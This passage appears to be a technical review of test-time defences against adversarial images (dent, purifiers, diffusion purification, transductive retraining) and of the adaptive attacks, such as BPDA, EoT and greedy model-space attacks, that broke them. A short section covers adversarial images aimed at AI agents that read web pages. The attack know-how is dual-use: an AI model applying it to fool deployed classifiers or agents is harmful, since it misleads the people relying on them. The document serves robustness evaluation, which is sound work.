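| Network | Static, AutoAttack | Dent+, AutoAttack run on dent+ | Dent+, AutoAttack transferred | Dent+, high-confidence PGD transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 57.3% | 80.1% | 61.7% | 58.4% |
| Wong | 42.4% | 69.7% | 48.9% | 44.1% |
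| Ding | 39.7% | 62.8% | 44.8% | 39.9% |

The researchers' 80.1% for the Carmon network is close to the 82.3% originally reported, which confirms that they had reproduced dent+ properly. But when they changed the attack, the apparent gain of nearly 23 points shrank to about one. Across all seven networks, the remaining gain was between 0.2 and 2.4 points.

Even this small gain may not be real, because the static and dynamic figures come from different attacks. AutoAttack is usually slightly stronger than PGD on a static network, so the static network might also have scored a little higher under high-confidence PGD. For the Carmon network, the difference is only 11 images out of 1,000.

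The attack run directly on dent+ was by far the weakest of the three, which strongly suggests gradient masking. Wang and colleagues had argued that dent doesn't obfuscate gradients, because its updates are deterministic, don't break differentiability and help even after a single step. These checks are reasonable, but none rules out masking caused by the term omitted from the gradient. Low entropy may also have made the attacks harder by flattening the loss, as near-certain predictions do in other defences.

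Model-space attacks, which repeatedly run dent's update and attack the resulting networks, changed the accuracy by less than a percentage point. An attacker therefore gains very little from simulating dent+ and needs only the static network and a loss that rewards confident errors.

The re-evaluation didn't cover plain dent or the learned blur, so it doesn't directly refute the gains for networks without adversarial training. But those gains were measured with the same kinds of attack that failed against dent+, so they would probably shrink under a similar re-evaluation.

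### Why more confidence does not correct an error

The gradient of the entropy shows why the attacker's loss matters so much. If dent could change the logits directly, one small step would move the logit of class k in proportion to

p_k · (log p_k + H)

This push is never negative for the class with the highest probability, and no other class gets a larger one, so the leading class stays ahead whether or not it is correct.

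Dent changes the logits only indirectly, through scales and shifts that affect many features at once. A step can therefore change a prediction as a side effect, and how easily this happens depends on how far ahead the wrong class is. The next table shows two misclassified images with ten possible classes. For each image, the eight classes not shown share the remaining probability equally.

| | Barely misclassified | Confidently misclassified |
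|---|---|---|
| Probability of the wrong class | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Probability of the correct class | 0.45 | 0.005 |
| Gap between their logits | 0.11 | 5.29 |
| Push on the wrong class | +0.133 | +0.063 |
| Push on the correct class | +0.073 | −0.026 |

In the first case, entropy minimisation favours the wrong class only slightly, and a small side effect could close the gap of 0.11. In the second case, the side effects would have to overcome a gap about 50 times as large, while the objective pushes the correct class down. The class-balance term in dent+ doesn't help much, because small changes to the logits hardly affect a prediction that is already nearly certain.

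Tent's assumption that confident predictions tend to be correct fails when an attacker chooses the images. *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (Ma, Fu and colleagues, 2025) measured this on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The error rate rose with entropy on clean images, but on images attacked with PGD it was high even where entropy was very low. Across several kinds of attack, those that caused a higher loss tended to produce lower entropy.

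They propose first changing the image to raise the entropy, which should move the image back towards a decision boundary, and then lowering the entropy. This at least addresses the right problem, but the image may still end up on the wrong side of the boundary. There is also reason for caution about their reported gains, because they added the procedure to an input-cleaning defence that Croce and colleagues had already reduced to less than 4% accuracy.

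### Choosing the order of the batches

The tests so far let the attacker perturb the images but not choose which ones arrive together. An appendix to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* removes this restriction. The attacker collects up to 256 images, perturbs them with the high-confidence attack, sorts them by their correct label and submits them in that order.

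| Network | Static, AutoAttack | Dent+, original order | Dent+, sorted by label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 57.3% | 58.4% | 51.8% |
| Wong | 42.4% | 44.1% | 40.1% |
| Ding | 39.7% | 39.9% | 36.2% |

With sorted batches, dent+ made all seven networks 2.3 to 7.6 points less robust than they were without it, so a defender would do better to switch it off. The researchers' claim that this completely breaks dent is an exaggeration, though, since the networks keep most of the robustness they got from adversarial training.

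The class-balance term probably explains the drop. Dent+ works on batches of 128, so 256 sorted images make two batches with about five of the ten classes in each. If the network labelled such a batch perfectly, the entropy of its average prediction would be about log 5, or 1.61. Spreading the predictions evenly over all ten classes would raise this to log 10, or 2.30. Dent+ can therefore improve its objective by assigning images to classes that aren't in the batch.

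This attack requires more control than the original threat model allows. A cloud service that combines requests from many users would make the attack difficult, because the attacker couldn't easily decide which images share a batch. But batches can also be unbalanced when nobody is attacking. Wang and colleagues mention consecutive video frames from a self-driving car as a natural source of small batches, and these frames are likely to show the same few kinds of object.

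## Cleaning the input before prediction

Unlike Dent, which changes the network to suit the images it receives, input purification changes each image before the network classifies it, to try to remove whatever an attacker has added. This is convenient because an engineer can put a purifier in front of almost any trained network without retraining it and, with many purifiers, doesn't need to know which attack to expect.

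Croce and colleagues re-evaluated seven purifiers, along with two defences that adapt the model. All nine were less robust than their developers had reported, and none improved a network that was already adversarially trained.

### What a purifier tries to improve

Like any dynamic defence, a purifier needs a substitute objective that doesn't require the correct label. Developers have written such objectives by hand, taken them from self-supervised learning, or relied on a generative model.

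HD, a purifier from 2021, has a hand-made objective. For each image it looks for a change δ that maximises

Σ −log p_k(x + δ)

where p_k is the probability of class k and the sum is over all classes. HD starts from a random point within 8/255 of the received image and takes 20 PGD steps of up to 4/255 without leaving that range. The network then classifies the result. The developers reasoned that a misclassified image has larger gradients than a correctly classified one, so the search should dislodge a wrong label more easily than a right one.

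However, the objective doesn't favour the correct class. If HD could change the logits directly, a small step would change the logit of class k in proportion to K·p_k − 1, where K is the number of classes. The leading class's logit would rise the most, as it does when dent lowers the entropy. HD can therefore correct a mistake only as a side effect of changing pixels, since each pixel affects many logits at once.

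Self-supervised learning trains a network on a task whose answers come from the data itself, so nobody has to label anything. One purifier of this kind, which Shi, Holtz and Mishne published in 2020, relies on label consistency. During training, the classifier also learns to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same image, a₁(x) and a₂(x), by lowering the loss

‖f(a₁(x)) − f(a₂(x))‖₂

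An attack is likely to disturb this agreement, so at test time the purifier adjusts the image to restore the agreement. It takes five PGD steps under each of eleven limits on how far the image may move, a total of 55 gradient steps, and keeps the version with the lowest loss for the final prediction.

ADP, short for adaptive denoising purification, uses a generative model, which has learned what natural images look like. A neural network s, called the score network, estimates which small change would make an image more probable. ADP adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, which should drown out the perturbation, and then takes ten steps of the form

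xᵢ = xᵢ₋₁ + α · s(xᵢ₋₁)

with a step size α that it recalculates each time. It repeats the procedure with ten different draws of noise, classifies all ten cleaned images and averages the probabilities. A single prediction takes ten passes through the classifier and 200 through the score network.

### Why gradients through a purifier mislead attackers

An attacker with white-box access should be able to run PGD on the purifier and the classifier together, but the gradient through a purifier is often useless. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) traces this to three causes. Some operations, such as rounding, have no useful derivative, and numerical instability can also make the gradient useless. Random operations produce a different gradient on every run, so the gradient from a single run may point the wrong way. And a procedure with many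 steps acts like a very deep network, in which the gradient can vanish or explode before it reaches the input.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. The seven included early generative purifiers such as PixelDefend, which kept only 9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when used without adversarial training.

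They also listed signs of faulty gradients. Something is probably wrong if a single-step attack beats an iterative one, if a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or if random search finds adversarial examples that PGD misses. A larger budget should make an attack more successful, and an attack with an unlimited budget should always succeed. Passing all these checks doesn't prove that the gradients are sound.

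### Approximating the backward pass

Backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, deals with operations that have no useful derivative. The attacker runs the real defence in the forward direction, but when computing the gradient replaces the troublesome operation with a similar one that has a derivative. A purifier g usually returns an image close to the one it received, so the simplest replacement is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. The approximation is then

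∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇ᵤ L(f(u), y), evaluated at u = g(x)

The attacker cleans the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and uses that gradient to update the original image.

Suppose a purifier rounds every feature to the nearest 0.1 before the linear classifier from the first section sees it. The example input (0.28, 0.06, 0.20) becomes (0.3, 0.1, 0.2), which scores 0.60. A tiny change to a feature doesn't alter the rounded value, so the true gradient is zero and PGD can't move the input. BPDA ignores the rounding in the backward pass and recovers the gradient of the undefended classifier. Two steps of 0.1 lead to (0.08, 0.26, 0.00), which rounds to (0.1, 0.3, 0.0) and scores −0.10, so the classifier gets it wrong.

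BPDA has to use the real purifier in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues replaced it with an approximation in both the forward and backward passes, the attack on PixelDefend failed completely. BPDA also tends to need more iterations than an attack with exact gradients, because its approximate gradients make each step slightly inaccurate.

The identity function is a crude replacement for a purifier that takes dozens of steps. To attack the label-consistency purifier, Croce and colleagues averaged the classifier's gradients over the purifier's intermediate images, so as to push all of them towards an error. With 1,000 iterations, this reduced accuracy from a claimed 51.02% to 3.7%. The purifier's developers had tested it with single-step FGSM images transferred from the static network. In their results, FGSM was often stronger than PGD, which is one of the warning signs.

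### Averaging over randomness

Against random defences, an attacker can use expectation over transformation, or EoT, which averages gradients over many random draws. Let t be the random part of the defence, such as the noise that ADP adds. The method works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[ L(f(t(x)), y) ] = E[ ∇ₓ L(f(t(x)), y) ]

The attacker wants to follow the gradient on the left and can estimate it by sampling the gradients on the right. The sampling error falls with the square root of the number of runs, so halving the error takes four times as many runs.

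ADP's developers combined EoT with BPDA, which approximates gradients, and reported 69.71% robust accuracy. The approximation was unnecessary because ADP consists only of passes through ordinary networks, which an attacker can differentiate directly. When Croce and colleagues used the exact gradients, averaging 200 for each of only ten Auto-PGD steps, accuracy fell to 33.7%.

### Nine defences re-evaluated

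The table gives results for all nine defences on CIFAR-10. The ℓ∞ budget was 8/255, except for closed-loop control, where it was 2/255. The static column is the accuracy of the same network without the dynamic defence. Cost is the time per prediction relative to that network.

| Defence | What it changes | Claimed | Re-evaluated | Static | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | Features, by solving a differential equation | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
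| Closed-loop control | Features, by pulling them towards typical patterns | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| HD | Image, by a hand-made objective | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Anti-adversary | Image, to raise confidence | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Label consistency | Image, by self-supervision | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Contrastive purifier | Image, by self-supervision | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
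| ATLD+ | Image, guided by an attack detector | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| AID-purifier | Image, guided by an attack detector | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| ADP | Image, by a generative model | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

(For closed-loop control, Croce and colleagues list 34.5% as the reported figure, but they measured this themselves when they repeated the original test. The developers had claimed 50%.)

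Five of the static networks were already robust. Adding a dynamic defence made four of them 1 to 5.5 points worse and left the fifth unchanged. The other four had little or no robustness. Adding a defence helped them, but only ADP helped by more than about six points. Even 33.7% is far below what adversarial training achieves with a single pass through the network.

Closed-loop control adds optimised offsets to each layer's features. Its developers mistakenly argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible because it would have to differentiate through this optimisation. Croce and colleagues instead treated the final offsets as constants. With this approximation, an ordinary 20-step PGD attack reduced accuracy from 34.5% to 9.5%, and Auto-PGD reduced it to 5.6%.

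HD's developers mainly transferred attacks from the static network. Croce and colleagues instead attacked a shortened version of HD with five steps rather than 20, using BPDA and EoT, and tested the resulting images on the full version. They did this for three adversarially trained networks, each named here after its lead researcher:

| Network | Static | HD, attack from static network | HD, worst of both attacks |
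|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal (2020) | 63.0% | 65.9% | 61.0% |
| Carmon (2019) | 59.2% | 65.5% | 59.2% |
| Andriushchenko (2020) | 45.0% | 54.1% | 45.2% |

The transfer attack alone suggested gains of 3 to 9 points, and the stronger test removed nearly all of them.

The contrastive purifier, by Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021), takes 40 steps to make altered versions of an image resemble each other more than they resemble other images. Its developers also tested it with attacks transferred from the static network, and reported 67.79% accuracy under AutoAttack but 63.83% under a simpler attack. Accuracy was higher under AutoAttack because it returns the unperturbed image when it fails. When Croce and colleagues attacked the full defence with BPDA and EoT, accuracy fell to 58.4%, slightly below the static network's 59.4%. They processed images in batches of 50 instead of 512, which may have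 weakened the defence, but their transfer attacks gave almost the same figures as the original paper, so the batch size probably made little difference.

AID-purifier trains a detector to tell attacked images from clean ones, then adjusts each test image until the detector classifies it as clean. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this reduced the network's robustness by about five points. On photographed house numbers, it raised accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1%, but Croce and colleagues point out that ordinary adversarial training would have given a static network more than 40%. A purifier can therefore look useful merely because the network it protects is poorly trained.

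### Why the anti-adversary defence keeps the same boundary

The anti-adversary defence, from the formal comparison of static and dynamic prediction, takes two gradient steps to raise confidence in the existing label. Its developers designed it to counteract attacks that lower this confidence.

A decision boundary consists of the images for which two classes tie for the highest score. To move the boundary, a purifier has to push some images across it. The anti-adversary defence pushes every image further into the side where it starts, so it can't move the boundary.

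The linear example shows this if its score is the logit of a two-class model. The attacked input scores −0.10, so the model is 52.5% confident in the wrong class. One gradient step of size 0.1 that raises this confidence moves the score to about −0.35. An input that scored +0.10 would move to about +0.35. The step increases confidence in both correct and incorrect predictions, but never changes the sign of the score.

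The argument holds for any number of classes when the leading class has more than half the probability, since raising its share can't make it lose the lead. If no class has a majority, another class could in principle gain faster, but the rare changes disappeared when Croce and colleagues made the defence's steps smaller.

A perturbation that fools the static network therefore also fools the defence. Perturbations that Auto-PGD computed on the static network reduced the accuracy of both to 63.7%. This is lower than the 66.6% in the table, which comes from RayS, the label-only attack, with 10,000 queries per image.

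The developers had run attacks of this kind and measured 86.0% accuracy for both the defence and the static network. The equal scores suggested that the defence did nothing. But the attack was barely working, since the network's accuracy on clean images was 88.0%, only two points higher. The attack was probably badly configured or stopped too soon.

### Advice for evaluators

From these cases, Croce and colleagues conclude that an evaluator should begin with transfer attacks from the static network, and perhaps from other robust networks. The evaluator should then run black-box attacks, including at least one that uses only predicted labels, to check that the dynamic defence is more robust than the static network. After that, the evaluator should run Auto-PGD on the full defence with several losses and restarts. If exact gradients fail, BPDA is worth trying with more than one approximation.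 For random defences, the evaluator can use EoT or fix the random numbers at each step of the attack.

Finally, evaluators should test every defence with an attack designed for it, and this attack should do better than the generic ones. If it does worse, as in the original tests of AID-purifier and the contrastive purifier, the evaluator needs to keep working on it. No single attack was the strongest against all nine defences, so the study couldn't offer a standard test.

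The researchers still consider dynamic defences promising and say their results don't refute the general idea. That is fair, since the failure of nine defences doesn't rule out that another could work. But the study contains little evidence to support this optimism, and the defences require much more computation. The researchers recommend reporting any gain in robustness alongside the extra computation it requires.

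*Robust Feature Inference* (Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2023) improves a trained network without adding computation at prediction time. The method uses training images to find the main directions in which the features entering the last layer vary. It scores direction u for class c by λ·(β_c · u)², where λ is the variance along u and β_c holds the last layer's weights for that class. It then keeps only the highest-scoring directions and removes the others from the last layer's weights.

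Singh and colleagues call this a test-time defence, but it doesn't adapt to test inputs, so it is static. The new network has the same size and speed as the old one, and an attacker can run ordinary PGD on it. They report consistent gains on several datasets under adaptive and transfer attacks. A purifier that takes hundreds of times as long should have to outperform simple changes like this one.

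### Purification with diffusion models

Diffusion models revived interest in purification. These are generative models that create images by removing noise, and they learn to do this at every level of noise, from faint to overwhelming. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one to build DiffPure. It first mixes the received image x with Gaussian noise z:

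x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · z

The diffusion time t* sets the amount of noise, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* rises to 1. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small, partly random steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

For CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, t* was 0.1. With the standard noise schedule, this makes α about 0.90, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32 on a scale where pixel values run from −1 to 1. The attack budget is about 0.06 on the same scale, so the noise is typically about five times as large as the perturbation.

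Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise makes the distributions of clean and attacked images steadily more alike. More noise should therefore hide the perturbation better, but it also erases the object. In their experiments, robust accuracy first rose and then fell as t* increased. The theorem doesn't guarantee robustness at any particular t*, because it doesn't specify how similar the distributions are at that point. It also compares whole distributions, whereas an attacker needs only a change that steers the denoising of one image.

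DiffPure's reported accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 was 70.64%, using a network with no adversarial training. This was over five points above the best network of the same design adversarially trained without extra data. On ImageNet, its reported accuracy was between 41% and 44%, depending on the classifier. One DiffPure setup kept 70.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, 70.9% under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 1, and 55.0% under StAdv, compared with 49.0%, 19.2% and 4.8% for a network adversarially trained on ℓ∞ attacks. If these figures had held up, DiffPure would have solved much of the problem of attacks that training didn't cover.

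Nie and colleagues took adaptive attacks seriously. Computing the exact gradient normally requires storing the intermediate results of every denoising step, which takes too much memory. They instead used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards, so the memory needed doesn't grow with the number of steps. In theory the gradient is exact, but in practice it depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver.

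### Lower figures for the same purifier

In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) found a better way to approximate the gradient. A diffusion model can remove a given amount of noise in many small steps or a few large ones, so the attacker can differentiate directly through a purifier with fewer steps, called the surrogate process, and use the result to approximate the full purifier's gradient. They ran PGD for 200 iterations with 20 noise draws per step on 512 images.

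Measurements of DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 now range over more than 30 points:

| Attack | Source | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA with EoT | Lee and Kim | 81.45% |
| PGD with EoT, adjoint gradient | Lee and Kim | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack, adjoint gradient | Nie and colleagues | 70.64% |
| AutoAttack, surrogate gradient | Lee and Kim | 63.60% |
| PGD with EoT, surrogate gradient | Lee and Kim | 46.84% |

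BPDA had broken several of the nine earlier defences, but here it was the weakest attack, probably because the identity function is a poor approximation to a long denoising process. AutoAttack was also weaker than plain PGD with EoT. Lee and Kim therefore recommend PGD with EoT for these purifiers, using exact gradients if there is enough memory and the surrogate process otherwise.

The same approach reduced the accuracy of GDMP, a diffusion purifier that uses extra guidance during denoising, from 75.59% to 24.06%. ADP fell to 33.48%, close to the 33.7% in the earlier case study. Under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.5, however, DiffPure still had 79.45% accuracy, about two points less than under AutoAttack, so the large drop was specific to the ℓ∞ budget.

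*DiffAttack*, another 2023 attack, gave nearly the same ℓ∞ result for DiffPure, a fall from 70.64% to 46.88%. *ADBM* (2024) also judged the earlier tests of DiffPure insufficient. It used full gradients, recomputing intermediate results when needed instead of storing them, and kept adding iterations and noise draws until the attack stopped improving. This check is sensible, though it takes a lot of computation.

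Around 47% is well above the 0% of an undefended network, so DiffPure seems to protect some images against an attacker who submits each one once. But it is far below the 73.71% of the static network that leads RobustBench, and later work suggests that even 47% is an overestimate.

*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) identifies a problem with EoT. Different noise draws can send the same image along different denoising paths, and a change that causes an error on one path may not help the attack on another. Averaging all the gradients mixes these conflicting directions. The paper's attack concentrates on the vulnerable paths instead, and needed only 10 to 30 iterations in its tests. The paper also argues against testing each attacked image only once, because an attacker who can resubmit the image needs the defence to fail on just one draw.

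*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) challenges the main idea behind diffusion purification, that the model pulls an attacked image back towards natural ones. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu argue that a gradient attack on the full system mainly attacks the diffusion model, so that the purifier itself produces images that the classifier gets wrong. This is plausible, since the denoiser is also a neural network and has no special protection. Once they allowed for randomness and repeated submissions, they found that the defence "collapses".

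### Purifiers from 2024 to 2026

Developers have responded with new purifiers, and most now at least attempt adaptive attacks. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) follows Lee and Kim's guideline and reports robust accuracy 17.22 points higher with its guidance than with another form of guidance or none. In a later comparison by other researchers, this purifier had 64.06% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly below the adversarially trained networks.

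Some newer purifiers have made much stronger claims. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, use a diffusion model to optimise the image directly. In each iteration, their purifier does the following:

1. It makes two noisy copies of the current image, one with a little noise and one with more.
2. The diffusion model denoises both. The lightly noised copy gives a fine estimate u_f, which keeps more detail but may keep some of the perturbation. The other gives a coarse estimate u_c, which is smoother but may lose detail.
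3. It combines them into a target, u_c + γ(u_f − u_c), and moves the image towards it.

If γ is above 1, the target goes past the fine estimate and exaggerates its differences from the coarse one. In one series of tests, γ = 1.5 gave the highest robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks, 87.04%, while γ = 3.0 gave 55.79%.

A second version, TARO-2-AA, also uses a model of what perturbations look like, taken from AAOpt, an earlier purifier by the same researchers. They train that model on adversarial examples, so TARO-2-AA loses some of the independence from particular attacks that makes purification attractive.

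Their main test used PGD with EoT, but it approximated the gradient through the purifier's many iterations with a single step. They then ran a stricter test on 128 images, using AutoAttack with EoT and differentiating through the whole optimisation:

| Purifier | PGD, one-step gradient | AutoAttack, full gradient |
|---|---|---|
| AAOpt | 85.12% | 85.54% |
| TARO-2 | 88.27% | 71.09% |
| TARO-2-AA | 86.91% | 87.50% |

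TARO-2's accuracy fell by 17 points when the attack used the full gradient, so the first figure was badly inflated. There was an earlier sign of this in the ℓ2 results. Under the one-step attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, TARO-2 had only 69.21% accuracy, and TARO-3, which uses three noise levels, had 68.86%. By contrast, all the earlier purifiers tested against both kinds of attack in this comparison did better against ℓ2 than ℓ∞ attacks. Wesego and Rooshenas suggest that smoother ℓ2 perturbations are harder to remove, but a weak ℓ∞ attack would also explain the pattern.

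The 87.50% for TARO-2-AA is harder to dismiss, because the attack used the complete defence. If it is accurate, an undefended classifier with this purifier is almost 14 points more robust than the RobustBench leader, which is doubtful for several reasons. With 128 images, the figure is uncertain by about six points in either direction. AutoAttack was much weaker than PGD with EoT against DiffPure, and the stricter test didn't include PGD. A BPDA attack lowered the accuracy of a similar version, TARO-3-AA, only from 93.59% to 93.04%, which suggests that this attack was hardly working.

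They also tried the low-frequency attack from *DiffBreak*, which makes smooth, natural-looking changes and doesn't follow the usual ℓp budgets. On 64 images, it reduced a version of DiffPure to 0.0% but left AAOpt at 85.41% and TARO-2-AA at 90.10%. Optimising the image may therefore improve on ordinary diffusion purification. But all of these results come from the purifiers' own developers, so they deserve the same caution that the earlier claims needed until someone else attacks the purifiers.

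Purifiers have also begun to appear in systems that combine vision and language. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests diffusion purifiers on web pages that an AI agent views as images before deciding what to do. The tests include DiffCAP, a purifier for vision-language models. The adaptive attack computes gradients through every denoising step and averages them over noise draws.

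The paper also checks whether the attack had converged. On 20 shopping pages, more iterations and an extra Auto-PGD run lowered one purifier's accuracy by another 15 points and a second purifier's by 2.5 points. Another check raised the budget to 128/255 on ten pages. That budget is enough to turn any page uniformly grey, so that an agent could only guess, yet the two purifiers still had accuracies of 30% and 35%. Unless guessing would do equally well, the attack failed to find perturbations that exist, and the accuracies at smaller budgets are probably too high as well.

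## Learning from the test batch

Most purifiers treat each image separately. A transductive defence instead trains a new model or updates an existing one on a whole batch of test images, then classifies the same batch with it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* tested several such defences besides dent. Only one was still more robust than a comparable static network under the strongest attacks, probably because of its secret random numbers and not because of anything it learned from the batch.

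Learning from test inputs also creates a weakness that static models don't have. When a batch contains images from many people, an attacker who alters some of them can change the predictions on the others.

### The game over one batch

The order of moves is the one described in the formal comparison: the attacker perturbs a batch, then the defender learns a model from it. Let y be the correct labels of the batch and U′ the perturbed images. The attacker wants to find

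max over U′ of L(Γ(U′); U′, y)

where every image in U′ must stay within the budget and Γ(U′) is the model that the defender learns from them. Only the accuracy on this batch counts. The model doesn't have to work on any other images, because the next batch gets its own model.

As before, the attacker knows everything about the procedure Γ except the defender's private randomness, such as the starting parameters of a retrained network. This randomness matters more here because a whole training run can depend on it.

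Dent resets after each batch, so the attacker faces the same defence every time. Other defences keep something between batches, such as updated parameters or stored images. An attacker who can see this state can plan each attack against the current model. Otherwise, they can run their own copy of the defence on the same inputs, but the copy will diverge from the original because it uses different random numbers.

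In the results below, the state does not leak and the batches arrive in their natural order. Both conditions help the defender. Dent, for example, did worse when the attacker could sort the images by label.

### Attacking a model that does not exist yet

An attacker who wants to solve this problem exactly faces one optimisation inside another, which is called a bilevel problem:

max over U′ of L(F*; U′, y), where F* minimises L_d(F; D, U′) over all models F

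Here D is the labelled training data and L_d is the loss that the defender minimises at test time. To compute the gradient of the outer problem, the attacker would have to differentiate through the defender's entire training run. BPDA can't easily avoid this, because no simple function approximates training a network the way the identity function approximates some purifiers.

Even with a perfect gradient for the current model, an attacker can misjudge their progress. A change to U′ that causes more errors on the current model also changes the model the defender will learn, and the new model may classify those images correctly. With private randomness, the same U′ can also lead to many different models, and the attacker has to fool whichever one the defender gets.

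The fixed-point attack is the simplest response. The attacker computes a batch that fools the original, static network, runs the defender's procedure on that batch, attacks the resulting model to get a new batch, and repeats. The attacker then keeps the batch that best fools the model learned from it. A transfer attack from the static network is the special case in which the attacker stops after the first batch.

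The greedy model-space attack makes each new batch fool all the models saved so far. One version of the attack maximises the average loss over those models. The other maximises the lowest loss, so it concentrates on whichever model is hardest to fool.

A made-up example shows why this helps. Suppose only three perturbed batches are possible, A, B and C. The table gives the share of each batch that each model misclassifies.

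| Batch | Original model | Model learned from A | Model learned from B | Model learned from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 10% | 80% | 60% |
| B | 65% | 80% | 10% | 60% |
| C | 65% | 50% | 50% | 45% |

The fixed-point attack begins with A, the best choice against the original model. The defender learns from A and reduces the error rate to 10%. The attacker switches to B, which would cause an 80% error rate on the updated model, but the defender learns from B and again reduces the error rate to 10%. The attacker then returns to A, and the cycle repeats without causing an error rate above 10%.

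The greedy attack also tries A and then B. In the third round it needs a batch that works against all three models so far, and both versions of the attack choose C. The defender learns from C but still misclassifies 45% of it. C is the only batch that the defender can't easily undo, although it wasn't the best batch against any of the three models and tied with B for second place on the original.

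More formally, the greedy attack approximates the problem

max over U′ of min over Ū near U′ of L(Γ(Ū); U′, y)

The attacker looks for a batch U′ that would defeat the models learned from any similar batch Ū. This goal is stricter than the original but easier to pursue, because U′ and Ū no longer have to be the same.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives robust accuracy at the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The AutoAttack and PGD columns are for images transferred from a static network, and the greedy column shows the stronger of the two versions.

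| Defence | Static network | AutoAttack | PGD | Fixed-point | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime masking and cleansing, ordinary network | 0.0% | 94.2% | 97.6% | 8.5% | 8.0% |
| Runtime masking and cleansing, adversarially trained network | 44.3% | 77.9% | 71.7% | 40.8% | 39.6% |
| Domain-adversarial retraining | 0.0% | 66.6% | 60.5% | 54.0% | 5.5% |
| Adversarial retraining with fresh randomness | 45.3% | 72.1% | 59.1% | 58.6% | 54.1% |

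Runtime masking and cleansing, a defence from 2020, updates its network for one test image at a time and keeps each update for the images that follow. It stores the training images along with perturbed versions of them, all correctly labelled. When a test image arrives, the defence finds the 1,024 stored images with the most similar internal features, trains the network briefly on them, and then classifies the test image.

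The defence's original evaluation used attacks on the original network and on the network as it stood one image earlier. Neither attack accounts for the update that the new image will trigger. With an ordinary network, accuracy under the transferred PGD attack was 97.6%, higher than the 93.1% on clean images, so the attack was clearly not a serious test. The stored images include ones perturbed by PGD, so the attack may have left a recognisable mark that led the defence to the right neighbours.

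Attacks that simulated the update removed nearly all of this robustness. The defence also weakened a network that was already adversarially trained, lowering its accuracy under attack from 44.3% to 39.6%. The main test used only 1,000 images, but five repeated runs gave similar averages of 43.6% for the static network and 38.5% for the defence under the stronger attack. In the main test, the updates raised clean accuracy from 83.2% to 90.9%, so they seem to trade robustness for clean accuracy.

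Domain-adversarial retraining uses a method developed for adapting a network to a new kind of data. For each test batch, the defender trains a network from scratch on the labelled training images and that batch's unlabelled images. A second network, the discriminator, learns to predict from the main network's internal features which of the two sets an image comes from. The main network learns to classify the training images and to produce features that the discriminator can't use to tell the two sets apart.

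This defence uses no adversarial training, yet it kept 54.0% accuracy under the fixed-point attack. The greedy attack reduced that to 5.5%. The fixed-point attack had been enough to break runtime masking and cleansing, but this defence failed only under the greedy attack. The result can also depend on which version of the greedy attack is used. On MNIST, domain-adversarial retraining kept 79.4% accuracy under the averaging version but only 6.2% under the version that concentrates on the hardest model.

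The missing label is probably the cause again. The discriminator checks whether the features of an attacked image look like those of a training image, but not whether they look like those of the right class. If an attacked image of a cat has the features of a typical dog, the discriminator has no basis for flagging it.

### Retraining with fresh randomness

The exception is transductive adversarial training, in the last row of the table. The defender adversarially trains a new network after each test set arrives, using new random numbers. The attacker trained ten networks by the same procedure and used the greedy attack to find perturbations that fooled them. These perturbations transferred fairly poorly to the defender's new network, which kept 54.1% accuracy, almost nine points more than the static network. Clean accuracy was also slightly higher, at 88.5% compared with 87.7%.

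The researchers called this result somewhat surprising, but the two networks faced different attacks. The attacker knew the static network's parameters but could only attack the retrained network with perturbations transferred from other networks, which usually work less well. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 showed a similar gap between white-box and transfer attacks.

As the paper describes the experiment, the defender trains on the original training set and uses the test set only to measure accuracy. If so, the defence is static rather than dynamic in the sense of this report, because the test inputs affect neither Σ nor Δ. It uses private randomness and does its training late.

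A later experiment supports this reading. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) also retrained a network with fresh randomness for each test set, but added a loss term that does use the test images, penalising the network if a small perturbation of a test image changes its prediction. Under the greedy attack, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 51.6% both with and without the term. On MNIST, the term lowered accuracy from 93.5% to 90.0%.

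These figures are also the closest thing here to a second test of transductive adversarial training. Palumbo and colleagues reuse the original 54.1% as a baseline rather than attacking that defence again. Their own version without the extra term is nearly the same defence, and its 51.6% is still well above the 44.8% they report for a static adversarially trained network. (They report 73.9% when the network may also decline to answer, but this counts declining an attacked input as a success.) The gain has therefore held in one rough replication with the same family of attacks. It is still an upper bound, and a better transfer attack might reduce it.

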